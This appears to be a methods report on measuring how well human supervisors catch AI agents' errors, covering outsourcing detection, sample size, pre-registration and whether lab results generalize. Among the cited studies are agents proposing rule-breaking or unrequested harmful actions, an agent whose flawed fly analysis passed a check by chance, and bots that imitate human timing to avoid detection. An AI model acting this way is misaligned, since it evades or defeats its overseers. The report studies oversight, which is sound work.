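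Paste records work best for written answers. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text into every open question. These rules and participants' own admissions together caught every response the researchers had found suspicious when reading the data. But supervisors mostly click "accept" or "reject", so they have nothing to paste. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's detector of AI assistance covers only open-ended questions. Asking for a written reason with each rejection gives the researcher text to examine.

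Records of copying text and leaving the page can also make the best supervisors look like cheats. Suppose 15 of 100 participants use a chatbot and catch 90% of the errors. Of the other 85, 25 copy claims into a search engine and catch 70%, while 60 hardly check and catch 27.5%, so the 85 average 40%. Excluding everyone who copies text and leaves the page removes all 15 chatbot users, but also the 25 careful checkers. The study then reports 27.5%, which is further from the true 40% than the 47.5% it would have reported with no exclusions. Building the search tool and sources into the study's own page avoids much of this problem, because honest participants no longer need to leave the page.

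Timing is weaker evidence of AI use than one might expect. The people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept that the response-time patterns they had taken as signs of bots on Prolific were not enough to establish that bots had taken part. They also show that bots built through prompting alone can complete three standard behavioural tasks. Westwood's system imitates human reading times and types its answers one key at a time, so keystroke records may miss it too.

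Screening questions can catch AI agents that complete the whole study. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) trained a classifier on answers to 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, such as whether a roulette wheel will land on red after a run of blue. When set to catch 95% of AI respondents, it wrongly flagged 1.3% of people. It also did well on models that were not in its training data, including ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude 5.0 Opus.

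Even so, most of the respondents excluded by the screening questions could be human if agents are rare. If ten of 1,000 respondents were agents, the questions would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 13 people. They would also miss someone who answers the screening questions personally and then asks a chatbot about the paid cases.

A researcher can look for participants who let an AI do the task by including cases on which popular chatbots make a known mistake. Suppose the study contains five correct answers that a chatbot consistently rejects, and unaided people reject each one only 10% of the time. If a person's mistakes are independent of each other, someone working without AI has about a one in 2,000 chance of rejecting four or more. Such cases become harder to find as models improve, and the researcher has to check that the chatbot still fails on them when the study runs.

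Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree to this and flagged none of them for AI use, compared with four of 50 without the request, though a difference that small could be chance. The request also stopped some browser agents. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude refused to take the survey with the request in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30. But a ban on AI has little force if researchers don't enforce it. Sehgal and colleagues looked at payment decisions for AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had banned AI, and found that researchers had approved and paid for all 60.

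Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave poor answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question. Choosing participants carefully looks more promising, since a few people account for most AI use. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the participants who provided good data to the main one. For an oversight experiment, the researcher should set the entry standard before seeing anyone's detection rate, or the selection will raise the average detection rate.

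If supervisors in the real job will have AI tools, banning them makes the study less realistic. Researchers can instead supply a chatbot and record how people use it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) gave 77 participants a chatbot built for the experiment and used software to log their clicks, typing, copying and pasting. The software also logged when they switched windows, since they might have been using other tools. An oversight study could give one group such a chatbot and have another work without AI, then compare their detection rates to measure how much the chatbot contributes.

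Watching participants is the most reliable way to keep the group without AI from using it. Expecting a human to read their work may also discourage them. In Almog and colleagues' experiment, participants pasted text into 10% of captions when a graduate student would judge the captions and 20% when ChatGPT would. Supervising everyone is expensive, and being watched can make people check more carefully than they normally would. A cheaper design randomly assigns some of the online participants to do the same cases in a supervised video session. If the supervised participants detect 40% of errors and the unsupervised ones detect 47.5%, outsourcing to AI is a likely explanation, particularly if the unsupervised group also repeats the chatbots' known mistakes.

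## Sample size, pre-registration and a worked design

Suppose a company wants to know whether paying supervisors more would help them catch an AI agent's mistakes. The agent does office work, and a supervisor approves or blocks each action before it happens. A violation is an action that breaks the company's rules. The hypothesis is that supervisors who are paid five times as much for each violation they catch will block a larger share of violations.

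Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens for this kind of job. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent fills a file with raw invoice rows instead, then proposes sending it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Only someone who looks at the earlier steps can see the problem.

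The study was too small to show which screen was best. Twenty people used each screen, and each person judged six bad actions. People approved 29 of 120 bad actions with the new screen and 39 of 120 with a plain log of the same facts. After adjustment, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 20 percentage points fewer approvals with the new screen to 4 points more. A study of this size would detect a true difference of eight points only about a quarter of the time.

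### The design

| Choice | This study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Two, assigned at random: an ordinary bonus and one five times larger | A single comparison keeps the sample affordable |
| Task | Approve or block 40 actions, with the rules and the agent's log on the same page | People can check everything without leaving the page |
| Errors | Eight violations each, drawn from 48 that the agent really proposed | The result shouldn't depend on a handful of errors |
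| Error rate | 20%, stated in the instructions | A realistic rate would make the session far too long |
| Ordinary bonus | 30p per violation blocked, minus 10p per legitimate action blocked | A check earns less than the time it takes |
| Larger bonus | £1.50 per violation blocked, minus 50p per legitimate action blocked | A check earns more than the time it takes |
| Demand check | Both groups read that careful checking is the aim, and ten extra actions at the end carry opposite demand signals | The larger bonus may reveal what the researcher wants |
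| Outside AI | A request not to use it, and video supervision for 40 people chosen at random | A chatbot could do the checking |
| Exclusions | Two attention questions before random assignment, and none based on behaviour afterwards | The bonus can affect later behaviour |

The larger bonus multiplies both the reward and the penalty by five, so people in both groups should block an action when the chance that it is a violation exceeds 25%. If only the reward rose, people would have a reason to block more actions without checking more carefully.

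A check that always reveals the truth is worth 6 pence with the ordinary bonus (20% of 30 pence) and 30 pence with the larger one. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision when they could see the agent's history. If a check takes 35 seconds, that time is worth about 9 pence at £9 an hour. Someone who cared only about money would therefore check every action in the larger-bonus group and none in the ordinary-bonus group. Everyone starts with £2, which covers the first four wrongly blocked actions in the larger-bonus group, and nobody's total bonus can fall below zero.

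Excluding people who work too fast, a common practice, could hide the effect of the bonus. Suppose careful people catch 45% of violations in both groups, while 12% of the ordinary group and 2% of the better-paid group rush through and catch nothing. The detection rates are about 40% and 44%. If the rushers are excluded, both rates are 45% and the bonus appears to have no effect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on judging people's ages with an AI's help, asked two attention questions before the task and turned away anyone who got either wrong. Screening at that point is safer because the treatment can't affect the answers.

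### How many participants

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. If detection is *p*₁ with the ordinary bonus and *p*₂ with the larger one, the number of independent error cases each group needs for 80% power at the 5% level is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For a rise from 40% to 48%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4896 / 0.0064, or about 600. The 40% is a guess, to be replaced with an estimate from the pilot. Hossain and colleagues' unpaid volunteers blocked 45% of bad actions with a basic prompt, but half of the actions they saw were bad, which probably made them more alert.

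Eight verdicts from one person give less information than eight verdicts from eight people, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With *m* errors per person and a correlation of *r* between one person's verdicts, the researcher must multiply the number of cases by a design factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and each group needs 1,440 error cases, or 180 people. A correlation of 0.2 means people's underlying detection rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.3, each group would need about 233 people.

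*Power contours* (2019) describes how to balance the number of participants against the number of trials to minimize total testing time. In this design, each person spends 22 minutes on instructions, practice, the demand check and closing questions, regardless of how many errors they see. The table assumes that the error rate stays at 20%.

| Errors per person | Design factor | People per group | Hours of participants' time per group |
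|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 600 | 249 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 240 | 135 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 180 | 136 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 150 | 172 |

Eight errors take almost the same total time as four and give a better estimate of each person's detection rate.

Statistical power here depends on the number of AI errors, so a study with many cases can still be weak. Recchia and colleagues collected 768 answers in their first study, but only a quarter were to questions the chatbot had originally got wrong. That left 96 such answers in each bonus condition, enough to detect a change in how often people overcame the chatbot's errors only if the change was at least about 20 percentage points.

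An eight-point gain is also optimistic. When Jain and colleagues offered a bonus, unaided accuracy on the sentences their AI got wrong rose by 5.7 points. Detecting a rise of that size from 40% would take about 354 people per group.

At an error rate of 2%, a participant would have to review 400 actions to see eight violations, which would take nearly four hours. Showing each participant only 50 actions, with one violation among them, would shorten the task but require 600 people per group. The bonus would also have to rise. Even at £1.50 per violation, a check would earn only 3 pence on average, and the bonus would have to be about £4.40 for checking to break even.

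### The budget

The session takes about 45 minutes, so base pay at £9 an hour is £6.75. Including the ten extra actions, each person sees ten violations and 40 legitimate actions. If people wrongly block 10% of the legitimate actions, the average bonus, including the £2 starting balance, is £2.80 in the ordinary group and £7.20 in the better-paid group. Yan excluded eight of 121 submissions, so recruiting 193 people per group should leave about 180.

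| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus group | 193 × £9.55 | £1,843 |
| Larger bonus group | 193 × £13.95 | £2,692 |
| Recruitment site's fee | One third, assumed | £1,512 |
| Total | | £6,047 |

The pilot and the experts who verify the violations cost extra. The researcher also needs a reserve for bonuses, because someone in the better-paid group who makes no mistakes earns a £17 bonus. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* offered $6 for 40–45 minutes, plus a possible $6 bonus, while Holstein and colleagues paid £1 plus an average of 81 pence for a much shorter task.

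These figures also help decide what effect size matters. The larger bonus costs £4.40 more per person. If it raises detection by eight percentage points, each person catches 0.8 more violations out of ten, so each extra detection costs £5.50. A company that loses less than £5.50 from a typical violation has no reason to pay the larger bonus.

### Comparing groups or the same people

If each person did half the actions under each bonus, lasting differences between people would cancel out. The study would then need 600 × 2 × (1 − 0.2) / 8 = 120 people in total instead of 360, provided the bonus affected everyone equally. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) gives a similar comparison for a typical effect in psychology (0.4 standard deviations). Detecting that effect takes two groups of 99 people or one group of 51 tested under both conditions.

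In the pilot for the 2026 trial of penalties for wrong answers, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, the difference between a person's accuracy with and without the AI had a standard deviation of 13.8 points. With 400 people, the smallest detectable average difference is 2.8 × 13.8 / √400, or 1.9 points.

Within-person designs suit comparisons that participants would notice anyway. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, each person did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. For comparing pay rates, separate groups are worth the extra 240 people here. Someone whose reward drops from £1.50 to 30 pence halfway through may feel cheated, and someone whose reward rises can guess that the researcher expects more effort. The company would also pay each supervisor at one rate, so separate groups match how it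 would pay them.

### Errors are a sample too

Researchers usually accept that their participants are a sample from a larger population. The errors are a sample too, because the company cares about every violation its agent might propose, not only the 48 in the study. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) pointed out that psychologists seldom account for the sampling of stimuli. The sample doesn't have to be perfectly random. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), it is enough that the researcher could have chosen other stimuli.

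Errors differ greatly in how easy they are to catch. Among Yan's participants who had to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. Showing both groups the same errors largely cancels out these differences in difficulty, but not differences in how much the bonus helps with each error. For example, a bonus might get people to notice a payment over the limit but not a file with the wrong contents.

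Suppose the effect of the bonus varies between violations with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 180 people per group, the sampling of people and verdicts gives the estimate a standard error of 2.86 points. If the study uses *K* different violations, the true variance of the estimate is

2.86² + 10²/*K*.

The table shows what follows from leaving out the second term, and how much power the study has when the analysis includes it.

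| Different violations in the study | False positives if the analysis ignores this variation | Power to detect eight points if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 42% |
| 48 | 8% | 70% |
| 200 | 6% | 78% |

Recruiting more people raises the false-positive rate. With eight violations and 720 people per group, the rate would be 46%, because the analysis would measure those eight particular errors precisely. Power would never exceed about 62%, however many people took part. Ignoring which participant gave each verdict is just as bad, since treating all 1,440 verdicts in a group as independent raises the false-positive rate to about 21%.

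The planned 180 people per group are therefore a minimum. With 48 violations and this much variation, restoring 80% power takes about 242 people per group. Brysbaert and Stevens checked formulas of this kind against another team's large word-recognition experiment and found them too optimistic. They recommend simulation, in which the researcher generates many artificial datasets with a known effect, analyses each as planned and counts how often the result is significant.

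A mixed-effects model can treat both people and errors as samples. In the notation of R, a statistics program, the model for this study is

blocked ~ bonus + (1 | participant) + (1 + bonus | violation).

The first bracket lets people differ in how often they block violations. The second lets violations differ both in difficulty and in how much the bonus helps. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) showed that leaving out terms like those in the second bracket can greatly inflate false positives. Jain and colleagues' model for the bonus had a term for participants but none for sentences, so its *p*-value of 0.049 doesn't account for a bonus that helps with some sentences more than others.

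Some researchers think this approach puts too much weight on averages. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten carefully chosen items are often enough, and that researchers should show the result for each one. In a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal a secret, Simonsohn found that nearly half of the 20 scenarios did not produce the effect reported for the average. Plotting the result for each violation takes little effort and is worth doing here, although with 30 verdicts per group on each one, the margin of error is about 25 points either way. But a company that wants an average detection rate across its agent's mistakes still needs a large sample of them.

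### What to register and report

Pre-registration means publishing the plan before collecting the data, so that readers can tell which analyses were chosen in advance. A good public example is the plan for the fact-checking experiment with calibrated probabilities in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024). In it, the researchers explain how they cut 78,982 statements to 41,969 and say that they will discard five practice cases per person. They name two primary outcomes, whether the verdict is right and how far the stated probability is from the truth, and treat measures of effort as secondary. They also give the sample size, the regression and the smallest difference the second round could detect, 1.4 points. The standard errors account for repeated observations of the same participants and statements.

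The plan also handles a decision that they couldn't make in advance. The second round depended on results from the first, so they listed four likely arrangements and promised to amend the plan before testing them. The experiment eventually tested five. The plan leaves out the payment rule and any exclusions of participants, which a study of bonuses can't do. For the worked design, the registration would include:

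- **Primary measure:** the share of the eight violations in the main task that each person blocks. False alarms and the share of actions for which people open the log are secondary.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** eight points, on the assumption that a missed violation costs the company about £5.50.
- **Limit on false alarms:** a rise of no more than five points. Yan set no such margin and so could not claim that the arrangements were equally good at letting necessary actions through.
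- **Stopping rule:** recruitment ends when 386 people have started, and nobody compares the groups before then. Testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result would raise false positives from 5% to about 14%.
- **Payment text:** the exact words, such as "You gain £1.50 for each action you block that breaks a rule."
- **Exclusions:** the two attention questions, plus a rule for people who leave early, whose completed verdicts stay in the analysis.
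- **Analysis:** the model above, with a simpler regression clustered by participant and violation if it fails to run.

The backup analysis matters because complicated models often fail to produce a usable fit. Recchia and colleagues pre-registered models with terms for participants and questions, and some of these models failed in this way. They reported simpler versions alongside the registered ones and listed their changes to the plan.

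Yan's study shows why the stopping rule should cover each group. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people only for the group that set permission rules in advance, so assignment was no longer random. Yan disclosed this and repeated the analysis on the original sample. The group that set rules in advance blocked 20 points less overreach than people asked to approve each action in the full sample, and 25 points less in the original sample.

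The final paper should report how many people started, left and entered the analysis in each group, along with detection and false-alarm rates, results for each violation and every departure from the plan. Kaur and colleagues provide a template for describing pay that covers the purpose of the incentive, the hourly base rate and the reason for it, the largest possible bonus, the formula, and mean and median actual earnings.

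### What each result would show

If the standard error is 2.86 points, as planned, an observed rise in detection of at least 5.6 points is statistically significant, and an observed rise of 2.4 points or less rules out a true gain of eight points.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Detection rises by 5.6 points or more, people open more logs, and false alarms stay within the limit | The larger bonus made people check more and catch more, at a 20% error rate |
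| Detection and false alarms both rise, but people open no more logs | People became readier to block, perhaps because they thought the researcher wanted it |
| People open more logs, but detection rises by 2.4 points or less | The bonus bought effort that didn't expose enough errors, so training or a clearer log is the next thing to test |
| Neither logs opened nor detection changes noticeably | This bonus isn't worth paying, but a group with compulsory checks would have to show whether people were already trying hard |
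| Detection rises by between 2.4 and 5.6 points | The study can't distinguish no effect from a worthwhile one |
| Detection rises only for violations visible in the action itself | People read the proposals more carefully but didn't investigate the agent's earlier steps |
| Detection rises online but not under video supervision | Outside AI may explain the gain, although 40 supervised people give only a rough comparison |
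| Detection falls by 5.6 points or more | The larger bonus did harm, possibly because the 50p penalty made people afraid to block |

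## Whether laboratory results hold in real deployments

A clear result from the worked design would apply to people recruited online who spend 45 minutes supervising an agent that breaks a rule in one action out of five. The company wants to know what its own staff would do over an eight-hour shift in which violations are much rarer. It might hope to carry over any of these from the study:

- **Direction:** whether a larger bonus raises or lowers detection.
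- **Size:** how many points it adds.
- **Level:** the detection rate itself, such as 48%.

A company choosing between two approval screens may need to know only which one works better. If it is deciding whether a bonus is worth its cost, it needs to know how much the bonus improves oversight. If it is deciding whether an agent is safe to run with a person watching it, it needs to know how well that person will oversee the agent, which is the hardest of the three to infer from laboratory results.

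### The debate in economics

Economists have argued for two decades about whether laboratory results hold elsewhere, mostly over experiments on generosity and trust. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that people in a laboratory respond to more than money. Moral concerns, scrutiny, context, the size of the stakes and who volunteers all affect the results, and these factors usually differ outside the laboratory.

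List's experiment with sports-card dealers is a good example of a laboratory result that didn't always hold in a real market. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was recording them. When a buyer there couldn't have the card graded and was unlikely to return, the price had little relation to the card's quality.

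Levitt and List write a person's utility as

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the social norm and *s* the degree of scrutiny. *W* is the value of the money and *M* the moral cost or benefit. With the ordinary bonus in the worked design, a check earns 6 pence on average and takes time worth 9 pence. If skipping it in front of a researcher feels bad enough to be worth 5 pence, the supervisor checks. If the feeling is worth only 2 pence at work, where nobody looks at single decisions, the same person stops checking, although the pay and the task are the same.

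The effect of an incentive can also fade over time. Levitt and List cite a field experiment by Gneezy and List in which workers who received an unexpected pay rise worked considerably harder for the first few hours and no harder after that. A 45-minute study of a bonus could easily miss such a decline.

The critique applies most strongly to behaviour with a moral side. Spotting a wrong total mainly takes skill, so a laboratory experiment should measure that ability fairly well. Its measures of effort and willingness are more likely to be distorted, because people like to look conscientious when someone is studying them.

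Colin Camerer replied in 2010 that these features matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that there was no evidence against experiments designed to mirror a particular setting. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, describe Camerer's distinction between a policy view and a science view. In the policy view, an experiment has to predict what will happen in a particular setting. In the science view, it tests a general principle and needn't predict anything about a given workplace. Al-Ubaydli and List answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions until more field experiments had connected the laboratory to the settings of interest.

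Kessler and Vesterlund think much of this dispute is about the wrong question. Most laboratory studies aim to find the direction of an effect, and few economists expect its size to be the same elsewhere. There is little disagreement about direction, since Levitt and List themselves wrote that qualitative findings probably generalize even when magnitudes don't. List has since defended the method in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), pointing out that without experiments economists would have only naturally occurring data.

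This defence is less complete for oversight studies. A company deciding whether to rely on human supervisors is taking the policy view, and it can't estimate how many errors they will miss from the direction of an effect alone.

Effect sizes sometimes carry over from the laboratory to the field. Researchers have repeatedly measured how much people speed up when a colleague works faster. In 11 laboratory experiments, a 10% rise in the colleague's output raised a worker's output by an average of about 1.5%. In 23 field studies of groups such as fruit pickers and supermarket cashiers, the average was about 1.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But individual effects varied so much that the middle 95% would run from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 4%. So although the laboratory average predicted the field average well, any single experiment could have been badly wrong about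 a particular workplace.

### When a direction carries over and a size doesn't

Kessler and Vesterlund use a framework from Armin Falk and James Heckman to show that the size of a laboratory effect carries over to other settings under stricter conditions than its direction does. The outcome is *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ), where *X*₁ is the variable the researcher changes and the rest are the other variables that affect the outcome. For the size of the effect to carry over, *Y* has to be linear in *X*₁, and the effect of *X*₁ must not depend on the other variables. For the direction to carry over, *Y* only has to consistently rise or consistently fall as *X*₁ rises, and the other variables must not reverse that relationship.

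A bonus that improves detection in the laboratory may also improve it at work, but by much less. In the earlier example of a bonus that works, supervisors check 80% of answers instead of 50%. A check exposes 60% of errors, so detection rises from 30% to 48%. If errors at work are subtler and a check exposes only 20% of them, the same bonus raises detection from 10% to 16%. Both the detection rate and the gain from the bonus are then a third of what they were.

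The direction of an effect can also reverse, usually when time is short. Suppose that in a study with no deadline, a checklist raises the share of errors a supervisor catches from 50% to 70% but doubles the time per action from one minute to two. At work, 400 actions arrive in an eight-hour shift, and any that the supervisor doesn't reach go through. Without the checklist, the supervisor reviews all 400 and catches 50% of the errors. With it, they review only 240 and catch 70% of the errors in those, or 42% of all errors. Testing the checklist with a realistic queue would have revealed this.

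### What changes at work

| Feature | Typical difference at work | Likely effect on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Errors are much rarer | Lower |
| Length of shift | Hours instead of minutes | Lower |
| Expertise | More training and practice | Higher, unless experience brings too much trust |
| Accountability | Misses have real consequences, but nobody reviews most decisions | Either |
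| Workload | Queues, deadlines and other duties | Lower |
| Power to intervene | Stopping the AI may need permission or cause a dispute | Lower |
| AI model | Newer and more capable | Lower |
| Visibility of errors | Evidence is spread across long logs | Lower |

Most of these differences bias results in the same direction, so a short study with frequent, visible errors will probably overstate how many errors supervisors catch in real deployments. The low-prevalence effect alone could explain much of the drop in detection between the laboratory and deployment.

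Expertise is the main reason to expect people to perform better at work than in the laboratory, but it can also change which interventions help. In the Google DeepMind study, quotations from search results improved the accuracy of new raters but did not significantly help experienced ones.

Supervisors' power to intervene affects how many errors they stop by changing how willing they are to act on the errors they notice. In a study where rejecting an action takes one click, supervisors might notice 60% of errors and reject 90% of those, stopping 54% overall. If stopping a deployed agent means phoning a manager, supervisors who still notice 60% of errors but call about only half of those would stop 30%.

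When an AI becomes more capable, supervisors can catch a smaller share of its errors even as fewer errors get through. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and supervisors catch 70% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 60 errors and miss 40. A newer model makes only 20 errors in the same number of cases, 4 obvious and 16 subtle. The same supervisors catch about 6 of these and miss 14, so their detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. A detection rate measured with the older model would therefore be wrong within one product release. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of error, so that others can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of errors.

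### Professionals reading X-rays and résumés

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment unusually close to real work. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients remotely, as many radiologists do in their jobs, on a screen resembling the one they normally use. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Their readings were scored against a standard provided by five experienced chest specialists.

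The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and fell when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The results were not significantly different for radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy.

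Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, nearly all the gain similarly came from choosing which cases to give people, and almost none from showing them the AI's probability. The similar results from medical specialists and anonymous online workers are some of the better evidence that such findings hold across settings.

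The radiology study also offers a rare check on whether absolute accuracy in an experiment matches accuracy in practice. Its participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists missed far more of the inserted cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Prevalence may explain why the two studies differ. Cancers in the mammography study were rare only in the clinic, while the chest X-ray study used hospital records in which abnormalities were fairly common. The match in the chest X-ray study concerns only how accurately radiologists read X-rays, and doesn't show whether they would use the AI's probabilities in the same way with a patient waiting.

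*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters, varied the quality of the AI. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés, and a random subset of the recruiters received recommendations from either a better or a worse model. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and more often picked the candidate the AI recommended, while those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved.

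More experienced recruiters drove these effects, so professional expertise may not make up for the other differences between a study and a job. The results also mean that a test with a mediocre AI may show supervisors at their most attentive. However, unlike arithmetic, screening job applicants has no agreed right answer, so the effects may be weaker in tasks where people can quickly check the AI's answer.

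### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide the most data on supervision in real use because many ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests users catch. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the user refuses 30, those refusals could include all five or none of them, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Measuring it requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

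Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic had a commercial interest in comparing testers with the automatic check, since it was announcing that the check would replace most requests. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the testers or the check would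 block harmless ones.

Even so, 13.6% is far below the 59.6% of excessive actions that Yan's participants blocked when they had to approve each one. Yan's participants knew their job was to supervise, and seven of the 18 actions they saw were excessive. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one dangerous command among many requests, which is closer to how developers work.

People did better in a browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands, in which the average player missed a third of the threats. The large number of decisions makes the estimate precise, but people chose to play, probably because the subject interested them, so they may not be representative. They also lost only points and a couple of seconds when they made a mistake. About a third of the commands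 were threats, so players had good reason to expect them.

Real users can also switch supervision off, which few experiments allow. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. If people catch 40% of dangerous commands when asked for permission, but a quarter of dangerous commands run without a request, they catch only 30% overall. An experiment could let participants turn the requests off and record how many do.

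Approving single steps may be the wrong behaviour to measure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic analysis in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. A study limited to "approve" and "block" buttons would miss these interruptions.

Data from real use are also limited, because people choose how to supervise the AI. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and only random assignment could show whether that or the approval method explains the difference.

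### What supervision involves in a working laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

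This complicates scoring as well as supervision. If the ground truth covers only final answers, a supervisor who rejects the fly analysis is scored as raising a false alarm, and one who accepts it without reading it is scored as correct. Experiments on agents therefore also need a standard for judging the method, and cases in which a bad method happens to produce a good answer.

In the same laboratory, an agent could also introduce an error when moving data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label would then be off by one video frame, but the code would still run and the graph would still look plausible. The lead researcher relied on a few simple plots to check for trouble, such as whether a walking fly's left and right legs alternated. Someone without the researcher's knowledge would have had little idea what to look for, however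 long they spent.

Passi and Singh argue that supervisors can step in effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Supervisors can seldom read everything a system writes. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that log at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. They also warn that supervisors without enough time or authority end up taking the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented.

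The fieldwork comes from professional agent evaluators who mostly review the work afterwards, so it can't provide a detection rate for other supervisors. It is more useful for deciding what an experiment should include. If a task shows every error on one screen and lets the supervisor stop the agent with one click, it leaves out much of what made supervision hard in this laboratory.

### Designs that narrow the gap

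Hiring professionals is the most obvious improvement, but it is expensive. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with the cost by having the same radiologists work under several conditions. In one version of their experiment, 33 radiologists read 60 cases four times each, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

Recruiting professionals is not enough to make a study realistic. List argues in *Field Experiments* that, for many laboratory games, a representative environment matters more than representative participants. In *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments*, Tan, Zhao and Zizzo (2023) compared 520 publications and found that field experiments matched the people and circumstances the papers made claims about more often than laboratory experiments did, particularly when testing policies.

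Longer sessions would also make experiments more like real deployments. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, while most participants in oversight studies spend less than an hour with an AI they have never used before. Researchers can run sessions over several days. They should also randomize when each error appears, because otherwise a fall in detection towards the end could just mean that the later errors were harder.

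Levitt and List recommend nesting experiments, or running closely related versions and comparing the results. In the worked design, the company could do this by changing one feature at a time.

| Setting | Ordinary bonus | Larger bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, 20% violations | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| Company's supervisors, 20% violations | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| Company's supervisors, 2% violations | 36% | 41% | 5 points |
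| Company's supervisors, live work | 27% | 30% | 3 points |

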